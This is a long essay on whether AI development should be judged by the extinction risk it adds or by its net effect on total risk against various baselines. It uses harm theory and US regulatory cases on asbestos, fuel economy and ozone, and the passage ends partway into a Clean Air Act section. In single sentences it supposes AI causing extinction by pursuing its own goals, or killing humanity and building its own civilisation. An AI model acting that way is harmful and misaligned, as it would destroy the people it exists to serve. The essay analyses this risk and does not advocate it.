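# Net Risk or Added Risk: Judging AI Development Against Different Baselines

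## Two tests for a risky technology and three baselines

Extinction risk is the probability that humanity dies out within a stated period. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI), meaning systems that match or surpass people at most intellectual work, could raise or lower that probability. Such systems might cause extinction by pursuing their own goals or by carrying out the orders of someone who wants mass death. They might also help prevent extinction from other causes, for instance by speeding up work on vaccines or helping governments avoid wars. *On extinction risk over time and AI*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, notes that the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, three of the main developers, have all said publicly that AI could cause human extinction. Whether they should build it anyway depends partly on whether reducing other dangers counts in its favour.

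Under an *added-risk test*, a decision-maker judges a project by the risk it creates and gives no credit for risks it reduces elsewhere. A strict version rules out any project that adds a significant risk of extinction. Under a *net-risk test*, the decision-maker compares total risk with the project to total risk under a stated *baseline*, the course of events used for comparison.

The LessWrong essay gives an argument for the strict added-risk test. If a society accepts a small chance of extinction in return for some large benefit, the same reasoning will favour accepting other tempting projects later. When each of *n* projects carries a probability *p* of extinction, the total probability of extinction is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is 63% for a hundred projects at 1% each. Promising to draw a line later does not help, because the society can put it off again each time for the same reasons,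 so the essay concludes that the society has to draw the line now.

It then makes an exception. If AI convincingly lowers the overall risk of extinction, developers may go on building it even though it brings risks of its own. That is a net-risk test, with the burden of proof on whoever claims the reduction. (The essay allows one more exception, for cases where the alternative is worse than extinction, such as a permanent worldwide tyranny. No comparison of extinction probabilities can settle those.)

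The essay needs the net-risk exception because its argument about accumulation also applies to inaction. A world that never builds AI still faces engineered pathogens, nuclear weapons and whatever people invent next, and those risks accumulate too. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) denies that there is any "risk-free baseline". He describes a choice between risky paths, and he expects the path without superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) to become more dangerous as other powerful technologies appear. People disagree about the size of this *background risk*, the probability of extinction from causes other than AI. One commenter on the LessWrong essay puts it close to zero for the foreseeable future.

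### Adding up the risk

Let *a* be the probability that AI causes extinction over some period, and *b* the probability that anything else does, after allowing for whatever AI does to help or hinder. Humanity gets through the period only if it survives both. If the two risks are independent, the probability of surviving both is (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*), and total risk is

*R* = 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

which multiplies out to *a* + *b* − *ab*. For small probabilities this is close to the plain sum.

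Suppose that without AI, *b* is 3% over a century. Since *a* is zero, *R* is also 3%. If building AI raises *a* to 1% but cuts *b* to 1%, total risk becomes 1 − 0.99 × 0.99, or 1.99%. The project passes the net-risk test because it reduces total risk by about a third. It fails a strict added-risk test because a 1% chance of killing everyone is significant by any ordinary standard. These numbers, like all the probabilities in the examples that follow, are invented only to show the arithmetic.

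If *b* fell from 3% to 1%, the project would still pass at any *a* below about 2.02%, the value at which (1 − *a*) × 0.99 equals 0.97. But *R* is never smaller than *a*, so a project whose own risk exceeds the whole background risk fails the comparison with a world without AI, even if it eliminates every other danger. If the LessWrong commenter is right about background risk, this limit on *a* is very low.

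The formula assumes that the two risks are independent, which is a simplification. The same weak institutions that let a dangerous AI system loose might also let a pathogen out of a laboratory, in which case the risks overlap and the total is a little lower than the formula gives. The verdict in this example is the same however the risks are related, because the total must lie between the larger risk and the sum of the two, here between 1% and 2%, which is below 3%.

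The tests also require different knowledge. If someone uses an AI system to design a pathogen, *R* is the same whether an analyst counts the deaths under *a* or under *b*. An added-risk test counts only the risk that the project creates, so someone has to decide what that risk includes.

### Three baselines

The 3% in the example is for a world in which nobody builds advanced AI. This *no-AI baseline* is a natural comparison for humanity as a whole, or for a group of governments with the power to stop every developer. A single company cannot bring about that world, so its managers may prefer to compare their plan with one of two other baselines. In the *status quo trajectory*, everyone, including the company, carries on as now. In the *rival baseline*, the company abstains and its competitors continue.

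Suppose a company is considering a safer version of its present plan. Let *b* be 1% whenever anyone builds AI, assuming that AI helps against other dangers no matter who builds it, and let *a* cover all developers' AI combined.

| Course of events | *a* | *b* | Total risk | Safer plan judged against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company adopts the safer plan | 7% | 1% | 7.93% | |
| Company keeps its present plan (status quo trajectory) | 8% | 1% | 8.92% | Passes |
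| Company abstains, rivals continue (rival baseline) | 5.5% | 1% | 6.45% | Fails |
| Nobody builds (no-AI baseline) | 0% | 3% | 3% | Fails |

The company can truthfully announce that its new plan makes extinction less likely, and a critic who accepts every number in the table can truthfully reply that the company makes extinction more likely by taking part at all. An added-risk test would require dividing the 7% between the company and its competitors, which the table does not do.

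This example assumes that abstaining lowers *a* because a race with fewer entrants is slower and more careful. It is equally easy to assume the opposite. If the company is the most careful of the group, and its departure would leave *a* at 9%, total risk without it would be 9.91% and the safer plan would pass against the rival baseline as well. The verdict therefore depends on a forecast of what competitors would do, and the company making the forecast has an interest in the answer. Some companies include this kind of comparison in their safety policies and call it marginal risk.

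A commenter on the LessWrong essay observes that if one laboratory doesn't build AI, other laboratories probably will, and that many arguments stop there because they assume coordination among all the capable actors is infeasible. Stopping there can hide a large increase in total risk. Suppose total risk is 8.92%, and would stay the same or rise slightly if any one of several companies left the field. No company then raises total risk above its own rival baseline, but together the companies have raised it from 3% to 8.92%.

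### What will happen and what people are owed

The status quo trajectory and the rival baseline are both forecasts. A baseline can also be based on what people are entitled to, and judging the same act against the two kinds of baseline can lead to opposite conclusions.

Philosophers studying coercion have used baselines to tell threats from offers. A threat is a proposal to make someone worse off if they refuse, and an offer is a proposal to make them better off if they accept, so both definitions need a baseline for comparison. Kiener explains in *Coercion* that Robert Nozick distinguished in 1969 between a statistical baseline, the normally expected course of events, and a moral baseline, the morally required one. The two usually coincide, as when a passer-by both expects to keep her wallet and has a right to keep it. They differ in Nozick's best-known case, in which a slave owner who beats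 his slave every morning proposes to skip the next beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer against the statistical baseline, because the slave expects to be beaten, but a threat against the moral baseline, because the owner is morally required not to beat him.

The company's safer plan has the same structure. Compared with the predicted 8%, the plan benefits people. But if people have a right that strangers not gamble with their lives, the company deserves no credit for improving on the prediction, because what was predicted already violated that right.

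Nozick's rule was to use whichever baseline the recipient of the proposal prefers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a consequence of Michael Gorr's proposal to let preferences decide every case. Customers would prefer free electricity, so a utility that proposes to cut off those who do not pay would be coercing them. Preferences are also a poor guide to extinction risk, because everyone would choose a baseline of zero and nobody can provide it. A right not to be put at risk by a particular company is easier to make sense of, since the company can respect it by not building.

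Alan Wertheimer tied the baseline to rights, counting a proposal as a threat if it would leave the recipient worse off than the recipient ought to be. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, he held that several baselines are useful and that the choice depends on what is at issue in the claim.

A moral baseline need not describe a world that has existed. Thomas Pogge argues that rich countries harm the global poor insofar as the poor are worse off than anyone would be under a just global order. He concedes that standards of justice are to some extent controversial. A similar baseline for AI would be a world in which governments supervised development competently and shared the results fairly. Total risk in that world might be lower than in any row of the table. If it were the baseline, people who disagree about AI would have to argue about what competent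 supervision requires.

Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, resists defining harm in moral terms. A falling boulder harms the person underneath just as much whether or not somebody pushed it, and a justified killing in self-defence still harms the attacker. This seems right for a probability of extinction. People's rights affect who may raise *R*, and on whose behalf, but they don't change its value.

### When something worse would have happened anyway

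Hanna defends the counterfactual comparative account of harm. On this account, an event harms someone overall if that person would have been better off in the closest possible world where the event does not happen. A net-risk test with a predictive baseline makes the same comparison, but with probabilities of extinction instead of wellbeing.

The account gives an odd result when a robber takes less than he planned. He sets out to steal 1,000 dollars but decides to take only 400. Had he not taken the 400, he would have taken the 1,000, so the account, read literally, implies that he benefited his victim by 600 dollars.

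The robber has still harmed his victim. He could have taken nothing, even if he would not have. The larger theft was his own plan and under his control, and intending a greater wrong does not make a lesser one harmless. The victim also has less than she had that morning and less than is hers by right. Tort law, which deals with compensation for wrongs, keeps such plans out of the comparison. Yelderman (2021) describes courts imagining a world free of the wrong. When a driver negligently swerves into oncoming traffic, they compare what happened with what would have happened had he stayed in his lane, though in such a simple case they could just as well imagine that he had not driven at all. Yelderman warns that other cases are more complicated, but the robber's is fairly simple, because a world free of wrongs would include neither the theft he committed nor the larger one he planned.

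A company that justifies itself by comparison with the status quo trajectory is in something like the robber's position, because that trajectory includes the company's own worse plan. If it had first drawn up a plan with *a* at 12%, it could pass by lowering *a* to 11%. The comparison does show that anyone choosing between the present plan and the safer plan should choose the safer one, just as the robber did better to take 400 dollars than 1,000, but it cannot justify the project as a whole.

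The rival baseline is harder to dismiss. If a second robber across the street would have taken the full 1,000 had the first walked on, the worse alternative is someone else's doing. The first robber still had no right to the money, and he could have shouted a warning. But someone who cares only about how much the victim loses has a reason to prefer his theft to his walking away. A company can make the same argument in the variant where its departure would leave *a* at 9%, but not in the version in the table, where its departure would leave *a* at 5.5%, because the rivals alone would do less damage.

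The result also depends on how one removes the agent from the scene. Norcross (2025), in *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance*, imagines an agent at a panel of buttons. Button 99 causes a victim terrible pain, lower-numbered buttons cause less, and button 0 causes none. If nobody presses anything, the victim suffers slightly more than from button 99. The agent presses 99. Compared with standing there and doing nothing, he has benefited her. Norcross then adds a second person, who would have pressed button 0 but wanders off on seeing the panel occupied. If the agent had never been there, the victim would have felt no pain, so on that comparison he has harmed her. A rival baseline for an AI company has the same ambiguity. If the company closes tomorrow, its competitors may hire its staff and read its published research. If it had never existed, there might have been less of a race among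 them.

Norcross concludes that an act harms someone only relative to an appropriate alternative, and that the context of the conversation determines which alternative is appropriate. In the button case, he finds it hard to imagine a context where that would be anything but button 0, which was as easy and safe to press as the rest. Eggleston, in *Some Acts Really Harm*, rejects this contextualism and defends the ordinary view that an act can simply be harmful. According to Norcross, Eggleston insists that calling the pressing of button 99 a benefit does not excuse it. They differ little on the practical point. Norcross thinks that once every option is on the table, calling an act a harm or a benefit gives the agent no further guidance about what to do. That seems correct for the company, whose managers should see all four totals. But unlike the agent in the button case, who could have pressed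 button 0, the company cannot choose a world where nobody builds, though governments acting together might be able to.

Other philosophers compare a person's condition with how it was before. On this temporal or historical view, both robbers' victims are harmed, and we don't have to speculate about who was waiting across the street. Unruh (2022), in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, argues that the temporal view is more plausible than the counterfactual one. *What it means for an event to harm* defends a historical baseline as part of a causal account, on which an event harms a person by causing them to be worse off. The historical view is awkward when conditions were already changing. If background risk is 3% a century now and on course for 6%, a project that brings total risk to 4% leaves people worse off than before but better off than they would have been. *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals*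 (2003) uses the historical baseline to define harm and, in many cases, the counterfactual one to set compensation in tort.

Harm can also be defined without comparing outcomes to alternatives. Seana Shiffrin holds that a harm is a condition seriously at odds with a person's will, whatever the alternatives were. In *Harm*, Rabenberg (2015) objects to such accounts with the case of a sorcerer who replaces someone's torn-off arm with a new one that aches and falls asleep. The patient is in a poor state, but it would be odd to say that the sorcerer has harmed him. The AI project that cuts total risk from 3% to 1.99% can be described similarly, since it leaves people in danger, but in less danger than before.

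Another of Shiffrin's points supports the added-risk test better. As Hanna reports it, our reasons not to harm people seem stronger than our reasons to benefit them, other things being equal, and the counterfactual account does not capture this. Hanna answers that a theory of what harm is need not also explain its moral weight. On this view, someone could accept every number in the 1.99% example and still reject the project because they think creating a 1% risk is worse than leaving a 2% risk in place. The objection is weaker here than when one group bears a risk for another group's benefit, because everyone exposed to *a* also gains from the fall in *b*. But most of those people have not agreed to the exchange, and some would refuse it.

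### The period, the people and the deaths that count

Even for a given test and baseline, the result can depend on the period studied. Suppose in the 1.99% example that the whole 1% risk from AI comes at the start, while background risk is spread evenly over the century. Over the first ten years, total risk is about 1.1% with AI and 0.3% without it, so the project fails. The two risks are equal at about 49 years, and the project passes over any longer period. If the same assumptions held indefinitely, even the company's 7% plan would pass against the no-AI baseline over any period longer than about 360 years. Few people would trust a forecast of constant background risk over so long a time, and a world that declined AI this century might find other protection or build a safer version later. Comparisons with the status quo trajectory and the rival baseline do not depend on the period in this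 way, because background risk is the same in those courses of events and only *a* differs.

A comment under the LessWrong essay argues that building AI risks extinction, but that success could bring a stable condition in which no more such risks are taken. If that is right, considering a long period favours building. The essay's argument that risks accumulate favours abstaining over a long period only if each risky project is followed by others like it.

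The result can also depend on whose survival the analyst counts. Bostrom distinguishes a person-affecting perspective, which covers the interests of people who already exist, from an impersonal one, which also covers future generations that may or may not come into being. Most people now alive cannot expect to live another century, so a project whose gains arrive late can lower the risk to humanity while raising the risk to them. An eighty-year-old, for example, will probably not live to year 49 of the example above. Analysts can also differ on which species to count. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Bostrom's original argument for putting extinction risk first concerned the permanent loss of all intelligent life on Earth, as after a giant asteroid strike. If AI systems killed humanity and then built their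 own civilisation, this would count as an extinction in *R*, though an analyst who counted intelligent life of any kind might not treat it as one.

*R* also leaves out every death short of extinction. Bostrom estimates that disease, ageing and other causes kill 170,000 people a day, about 62 million a year, and hopes that superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths. In a test that counts only extinction, a cure for ageing doesn't count in an AI project's favour. Once ordinary deaths count, the no-AI baseline looks far worse for people now living, nearly all of whom would die within the century anyway. The eighty-year-old who loses from the project on extinction risk alone might then gain from it. For someone who gives equal weight to every future generation, ordinary deaths change the comparison much less, because extinction would also prevent all future lives.

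## Risk against risk in American regulation

American agencies regulate workplaces, cars, chemicals and air to prevent deaths, and since at least the 1980s critics have asked whether some of their rules also cause deaths. To answer, an agency has to apply a net-risk test to its own rule, which requires a baseline. Courts have sent decisions back to agencies that ignored deaths their rules might cause. In one case the judges also objected to a baseline that exaggerated the rule's benefits.

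In *Redistributing Risk* (1985), Whipple observed that a safety rule may reduce risk or may only move it from one technology or group of people to another. One of his examples was the pesticide EDB, whose leading alternatives had been studied less and might have been no safer. He also thought that many, if not most, safety measures reduce risk without conspicuously shifting it, and that nobody knew how common the exceptions were.

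Ten years later, *Risk vs. Risk* (1995), a volume edited by Graham and Wiener, provided terms for the problem. When a regulator acts to reduce a *target risk*, the measure may create a *countervailing risk* that cancels some or all of the gain. Countervailing risks come in four types, depending on whether the new harm is of the same kind as the old one and whether it falls on the same people.

| | Same people | Different people |
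|---|---|---|
| **Same kind of harm** | *Offset*: mechanics stop inhaling asbestos from brakes but inhale another cancer-causing fibre | *Transfer*: airbags save adults in crashes but kill some children |
| **Different kind of harm** | *Substitution*: people breathe less ozone, which damages the lungs, but get more ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer | *Transformation*: fewer brake workers die of cancer, but more motorists die because the new brakes work less well |

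An offset requires only subtraction. With a substitution, somebody has to decide how much skin cancer is as bad as a given amount of lung disease. Transfers and transformations add a fairness problem, because the people who bear the new risk may gain nothing from the reduction in the old one.

### Deaths from the cost of a rule

A rule can also cause deaths by making people poorer. Firms pass on the cost of compliance as higher prices, lower wages, fewer jobs or lower profits, which leaves households with less to spend. People with less money tend to die earlier because they get less medical care, eat worse food and drive less safe cars. A rule that costs enough will therefore cause more deaths than it prevents. This argument is known as health-health analysis.

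Suppose that a rule saves *S* lives at a cost of *C* dollars, and that every *K* dollars of cost leads to one death. Then

net lives saved = *S* − *C*/*K*

which is positive only when the cost per life saved, *C*/*S*, is below *K*. The comparison has deaths on both sides, so nobody has to put a price on a life.

Judge Stephen Williams of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, made the argument in a concurring opinion in *International Union, UAW v. Occupational Safety & Health Administration* (1991). The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had told employers in almost every industry to lock machines so they could not start during servicing. It expected the rule to prevent 122 deaths and 28,400 injuries involving missed workdays each year. The union wanted OSHA to follow Congress's strict standard for toxic substances, which requires the agency to protect workers as far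 as feasible. Manufacturers wanted it to weigh costs against benefits. The court held that the statute permitted cost-benefit analysis for ordinary machinery and sent the rule back for a better explanation.

Williams wrote separately because the union seemed to assume that the feasibility standard always protects workers better. He doubted this partly because the Supreme Court had already ruled that OSHA may act only against a "significant" risk. If finding a significant risk leads to rules limited only by what an industry can survive, he argued, judges will set the threshold high and smaller risks will go unregulated. If OSHA weighs costs and benefits, it can also act against a slight risk that is cheap to remove. A strict added-risk test for AI also depends on which risks count as "significant", and the more drastic the consequence of calling a risk significant, the more pressure there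 will be not to do so.

His second reason was the effect of lower incomes. He cited Hadley and Osei, who found that a 1% increase in income was associated with a fall in mortality of about 0.05%. He also cited Keeney's estimate that each $7.5 million of regulatory cost may, under certain assumptions, induce one death. On that estimate, the machinery rule could cost up to $915 million a year before it caused more deaths than the 122 it prevented, leaving injuries aside. Keeney elsewhere used $12 million per death as an example, and Williams suggested that such a figure could cap the value of life that agencies reach by other methods. Spending more than the cap to save a life would, other things being equal, cause a net loss of lives.

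The two studies are much further apart than they look. Suppose a million people each earn $20,000 a year, and 8,000 of them die in a typical year. A rule that costs them 1% of their income costs $200 million. If mortality rises by 0.05%, four more people die. That is $50 million per death, almost seven times Keeney's figure of $7.5 million. Other incomes and death rates would give other results, but at this death rate, people would have to earn only $3,000 a year for the two figures to match.

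Williams acknowledged that the correlation might run the other way, since healthy people can earn more. Education or a strong work ethic might also raise both income and life expectancy. To the extent that these explanations are right, taking money from people will kill fewer of them than the correlation implies, and the true *K* is higher. An economist would say that compliance spending leaves society as a whole with less, even though it pays people such as the makers of the locks an employer buys, because those people could have made something else. Williams claimed only that nobody should assume stricter rules always save lives. The objections don't refute that claim, but they leave *K* too uncertain to settle any case where the two risks are not far apart.

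### Fuel economy and the weight of cars

The following year Williams wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Competitive Enterprise Institute v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (1992). Congress required the cars sold by each major carmaker to average 27.5 miles per gallon, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) could raise or lower that standard. Several carmakers and the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that opposes much regulation, asked NHTSA to lower it. NHTSA considered lowering it to 26.5 for the 1990 model year but kept it at 27.5. The institute argued that this would lead to more deaths, because carmakers would build smaller cars to meet the standard and people in small cars are more likely to die in a crash.

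NHTSA agreed that large cars are safer but denied that its decision would make anyone less safe. It pointed out that between the 1982 and 1987 model years average fuel economy had risen from 26.6 to 28.2 miles per gallon while the average new car had gained only two pounds. The majority replied that NHTSA should have compared cars under a stricter standard with cars under a looser one. Petrol had become cheaper and buyers wanted bigger cars, so without the standard the average car would have gained much more than two pounds, an effect that the historical baseline had hidden. The judges rejected an argument about airbags and anti-lock brakes on the same ground, since nobody suggested that the fuel standard had brought these devices to market.

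They also considered whether large cars merely transfer risk to the people they hit. If so, a country where every car was small might have fewer deaths. The majority doubted this, because cars also hit trucks and trees, and crashes between cars caused less than half of car occupants' deaths.

The majority did not order NHTSA to lower the standard. In the majority's hypothetical, NHTSA could have accepted 200 to 500 extra deaths a year for ten years in return for lower oil imports, if it admitted the trade and explained why it was worth making. This requirement is weaker than a net-risk test because it still allows an agency to raise the risk of death openly.

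Chief Judge Mikva dissented. He thought that imagining a world without fuel standards was a dubious way to overturn a decision, and he saw no natural limit to this reasoning, since a standard of 15 miles per gallon would allow even heavier cars. NHTSA also had evidence for its forecast. Ford had testified that it would not change its plans for 1990 and would use credits from earlier years, when its cars had beaten the standard. Ford and General Motors had also recently made their cars heavier and more fuel-efficient at the same time.

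The institute eventually lost on the evidence about one side of the comparison that the first ruling had established. According to ELR's summary of a later ruling, *Competitive Enterprise Institute v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration*, NHTSA still had not responded adequately to the study behind the safety argument, but the court let its decision stand. No carmaker had said on the record that it would have built heavier cars under a lower standard. Several had asked for the lower standard and might have strengthened their case by saying this, so their silence is some evidence against the claimed effect on car weight.

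### Asbestos and what replaces it

In 1989 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned nearly all products containing asbestos, a fire-resistant mineral whose dust causes lung cancer and other fatal diseases. It acted under the Toxic Substances Control Act, which at the time required the agency to address unreasonable risks by the least burdensome adequate means. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, sent the ban back to the agency.

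One reason was that EPA had refused to weigh the harm from whatever would replace asbestos, even where the likely substitutes were also carcinogens. EPA argued that it should not delay action on a serious and well-understood danger until it had measured the risk of every alternative. The judges answered that "a death is a death", whichever substance causes it. Once somebody produced credible evidence that a substitute was dangerous, EPA had to compare it with asbestos, though the judges did not expect the agency to seek out and test every substitute.

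Brakes accounted for nearly three-quarters of the deaths that EPA expected to prevent. The substitutes seemed adequate for new cars, since most already had asbestos-free disc brakes. They were more doubtful as replacement brakes for older cars, because engineers had designed those braking systems around asbestos. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers, in a study that EPA had commissioned, concluded that the substitutes might or might not be safe. EPA replied that NHTSA would soon regulate them. The court pointed out that regulation might not help if the problem was technical.

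For water and sewage pipes, the likely replacements were iron and PVC, a plastic made from the carcinogen vinyl chloride. EPA expected its ban on asbestos pipe to save about three lives over thirteen years, and it conceded that making PVC pipe might carry a similar cancer risk. The court added that EPA had elsewhere estimated up to twenty deaths a year from PVC plants. That comparison overstated the ban's added risk, because the twenty deaths came from the whole PVC industry and the ban would add only those caused by making more PVC pipe, which EPA had not calculated. EPA also estimated that stringent controls might cut the twenty deaths to one.

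The judges also objected to EPA's baseline. EPA had compared a world with no further regulation under the Act to a world with no asbestos manufacturing, and it had expressly refused to compare the ban with a workplace that used the best controls already available. Manufacturers claimed that such controls could cut exposure from brakes by as much as 90%. If they did, and deaths fell in proportion, a ban on brakes that saved a hundred lives compared with existing practice would save only ten compared with a workplace that used the controls. EPA could object that real workplaces would not meet this standard, and in defending its exposure estimates for pipe it did say that contractors seldom obey safety rules. But the court was asking what other regulation might achieve, and EPA could not simply assume the absence of controls that it had the power to require.

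The opinion's figures make a health-health calculation possible, though the opinion does not include one. The last two columns below divide the cost of the ban by Keeney's $7.5 million and by the $50 million from the earlier example, without adjusting for inflation between the studies.

| Part of the ban | Cost, $ million | Lives saved | Deaths from cost, $7.5 million each | Deaths from cost, $50 million each |
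|---|---|---|---|---|
| All products | 450–800 | 148 or 202 | 60–107 | 9–16 |
| Pipe | 128–227 | 3 | 17–30 | 2.6–4.5 |
| Coatings | 46–181 | 3.33 | 6–24 | 0.9–3.6 |
| Shingles | 23–34 | 0.32 | 3.1–4.5 | 0.5–0.7 |
| Paper | 4–5 | 0.60 | 0.5–0.7 | 0.1 |

The lower total for all products counts a life saved later as less than a life saved now. The whole ban passes easily on either figure because of the brake ban. The pipe ban fails badly on the first figure and could pass or fail on the second, and the shingle ban fails on both. But EPA counted only lives saved by 2000, although asbestos diseases can take decades to appear. The court criticised this too, since it left the true benefits unknown.

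The D.C. Circuit had found a similar fault in the machinery rule. OSHA had applied one requirement across industries whose injury rates ranged from high to zero, without explaining why workers at sewing machines needed the same protection as workers in paper mills. A project that lowers total risk may contain parts that only raise it, and an analyst who looks only at the total will miss them.

### Ozone as a pollutant and a sunscreen

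Ground-level ozone inflames the lungs, especially in children who play outdoors and people with asthma. It also absorbs a little of the sun's ultraviolet-B light, which causes skin cancer and probably contributes to cataracts. In 1997 the EPA tightened its limit on ozone to 0.08 parts per million, averaged over eight hours. Opponents of the limit, including the American Trucking Associations, argued that cleaner air would let more ultraviolet light through.

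EPA's *National Ambient Air Quality Standards for Ozone* (2003) recounts the litigation that followed. EPA had taken the view that Congress did not intend it to consider this indirect benefit of a pollutant. In *American Trucking Associations v. EPA* (1999), the D.C. Circuit disagreed and told EPA to determine whether ground-level ozone has any benefit and, if so, to assess its "net adverse health effect". In 2001 the Supreme Court overturned another part of the ruling, on whether Congress had given EPA too much power, but EPA had not asked it to review the part about ultraviolet light. Lutter and Gruenspecht thought the fate of the 1997 limit depended heavily on how EPA answered the D.C. Circuit.

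EPA had fairly direct evidence of ozone's harms. Researchers had exposed volunteers to ozone in laboratories and observed effects at 0.08 parts per million over six to eight hours. EPA estimated that a looser limit of 0.09 would raise the number of children exposed to worrying levels in nine urban areas from about 100,000 to more than 300,000, and the number whose lung function fell by a fifth or more at least once a year from 58,000 to 97,000. EPA acknowledged that these figures were very uncertain, partly because it lacked data on how often the same children play outside on high-ozone days.

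Estimating the benefit took more steps. Typical summer ozone pollution in the eastern United States is less than 1% of all the ozone between the ground and space. A 1% loss of total ozone raises the biologically effective dose of ultraviolet light by roughly 1.1% to 1.8%, depending on the type of harm. Each 1% increase in ultraviolet-B raises the incidence of the common skin cancers by 1.8% to 2.85%, and perhaps 1% or 2% of these cases are fatal. Multiplying the two increases gives a rise of about 2% to 5% in these cancers if 1% of total ozone is permanently lost. But the new limit would remove only part of the pollution, which is mostly a summer problem.

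EPA rejected static calculations of this sort because ground-level ozone varies widely from hour to hour and between parts of the same city. Its effect on skin cancer also depends on cloud, other pollutants, the angle of the sun and how much time people spend outdoors. Some commenters accused the agency of a double standard, because it had estimated the cancers caused by damage to the ozone layer high in the atmosphere. EPA answered that this layer is vast and stable, so local differences in weather and behaviour average out beneath it. The cancer studies compared broad bands of latitude and were too coarse to show the effect of small local changes near the ground.

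The agency kept the limit at 0.08. It argued that the benefit of ozone was too uncertain to justify weaker protection against demonstrated harm to the lungs, and that the benefit would probably be very small even on plausible assumptions. The second argument is stronger, because uncertainty alone does not show that a benefit is small, and an agency that gives no weight to whatever it cannot estimate well will sometimes ignore a large effect. This is an example of evidential asymmetry. Assessing claims that AI would prevent pandemics also requires deciding how far to discount the side with weaker evidence.

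### Side benefits and the burden of proof

EPA's notice also mentions high-dose animal tests suggesting that ozone can deplete vitamin E in the skin and leave it more vulnerable to ultraviolet light. If the same happens in people, reducing ozone would help protect their skin even as it let more ultraviolet light through, and EPA thought that even a small effect of this kind might cancel the extra cancers. Rascoff and Revesz complained in 2002 that analysts count countervailing risks but overlook such side benefits. A net-risk test should count both. If burning less petrol also prevented deaths from dirty air, those prevented deaths should have been weighed against the deaths in smaller cars. A defender of narrower analysis could reply that regulating the cause directly may be a cheaper way to obtain a side benefit. That may be a reason to choose a different rule, but the existing rule would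 still have its side benefit.

In *What's the Risk in Risk?*, a review of Graham and Wiener's book, Esty reported that "risk" had become a dirty word among many environmentalists because they believed that risk analysis slowed regulation down. Carol Browner, who ran EPA under President Clinton, had removed the word from the agency's list of guiding principles, reportedly at the urging of environmental groups.

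The aftermath of the asbestos decision partly supports their complaint. Rothschild (2024) writes that people long regarded the Toxic Substances Control Act as a dead letter because EPA had failed to ban even asbestos. When a regulator must complete a full comparison before it acts, the existing danger continues in the meantime. In the asbestos case, the burden of proof favoured people who wanted to keep selling a carcinogen. The LessWrong essay's exception for AI puts the burden on the developers instead. Two people who accept a net-risk test and agree about the evidence can still disagree about what should happen while that evidence is incomplete.

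### From repeated deaths to extinction

In Graham and Wiener's terms, a ban on advanced AI would be a safety measure whose target risk is extinction from AI and whose countervailing risk is whatever background risk AI would have removed. This trade is an offset, the simplest of their four types, only if the two risks arrive at the same time. Extinction is the same harm whatever its cause, and it falls on everyone alive when it happens, but risks that arrive at different times fall partly on different people.

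The fuel economy ruling applies to AI with little change. A fall in background risk in the years after companies build advanced AI wouldn't show that AI caused it, just as two pounds of extra weight didn't show that the fuel standard had no effect. The asbestos ruling is useful against arguments that offer only two options. Comparing building superintelligence as fast as possible with never building it leaves out slower development, stronger controls and narrower systems, such as a program that only designs vaccines. Some of these might achieve much of the reduction in background risk while adding less risk from AI.

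These numbers cannot be applied to the risk of human extinction from AI. OSHA could estimate that its rule would save 122 lives a year because workers were already dying in known numbers, and it could count the deaths again after the rule took effect. Nobody can estimate the probability of human extinction from past cases. If asbestos-free brakes turn out to be dangerous, the regulator can see the crashes and allow the old brakes back, but nobody could correct a mistake that caused extinction. The value of *K* does not help either, because it describes how small changes in income affect the number of people who die in an ordinary year.

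An AI company is also in a different position from a regulator. EPA's asbestos ban applied to every American manufacturer and importer, so no company could defend its own sales by saying that a competitor would replace them. The substitutes that worried the court were other materials. If an AI company abstains, the likely substitute is a competitor's AI, which may be safer or more dangerous. Congress had also given the agencies their authority and told them what to consider, and opponents could challenge their decisions in court. The asbestos court objected, among other things, that EPA had revealed a method of estimating exposure only after its public hearings had closed, when nobody could test it. None of these statutes requires an AI company to submit its own estimate of total risk to that kind of scrutiny.

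## Net emissions and the choice of baseline under the Clean Air Act

The owner of a large American factory or power station must work out, before rebuilding part of it, whether the plant will pollute more afterwards. Congress created this requirement in 1977, when it added a permit programme called New Source Review to the Clean Air Act. A new plant needs a permit before construction starts. An existing plant needs one only for a "modification", which the Act defines as a change that increases the amount of any air pollutant the plant emits. Owners who leave their old plants unchanged need no permit, because Congress was trying to balance cleaner air against economic growth.

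A plant that needs a permit can still go ahead. Where the air meets federal standards, the owner must install the best available pollution controls and show that the plant will not push the area over the limit. Where the air is already too dirty, the owner must reach the lowest achievable emission rate and arrange cuts at other plants so that emissions in the region do not rise. These requirements can be expensive, and owners, states and environmental groups have argued for more than forty years about what counts as an increase in emissions.

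### The calculation

The current rules are in the eCFR's *Prevention of significant deterioration of air quality*, part of the federal government's online code of regulations. The owner takes each pollutant separately and compares the plant's past emissions with its forecast emissions after the change. If the project alone causes a significant increase, the owner then counts other recent changes at the same site:

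net increase = (*F* − *B*) + *I* − *D*

Here *F* is the forecast, *B* is the baseline, and *I* and *D* are the other increases and decreases. The plant needs a permit only if both the project's own increase and the net increase reach a threshold. For sulphur dioxide, a gas from burning coal and oil that causes acid rain, the threshold is 40 tons a year.

Suppose a cement works has emitted 1,000 tons of sulphur dioxide a year for the past five years. Eight years ago it emitted 1,600, and after a renovation it will emit 1,500. That is 500 tons more than in recent years, an increase of more than twelve times the threshold, but 100 tons less than eight years ago. If the baseline is eight years ago, the owner needs no permit. (Plants in this section's examples are invented unless a company is named.)

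If the owner has to use the recent figure, another change at the site, such as closing a separate boiler that emitted 480 tons, could still bring the net increase down to 20 tons, which is below the threshold. The closure counts only if it happened no more than five years before construction began, regulators can enforce it, and the reduction matters about as much for public health as the increase does.

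### Which past and which future

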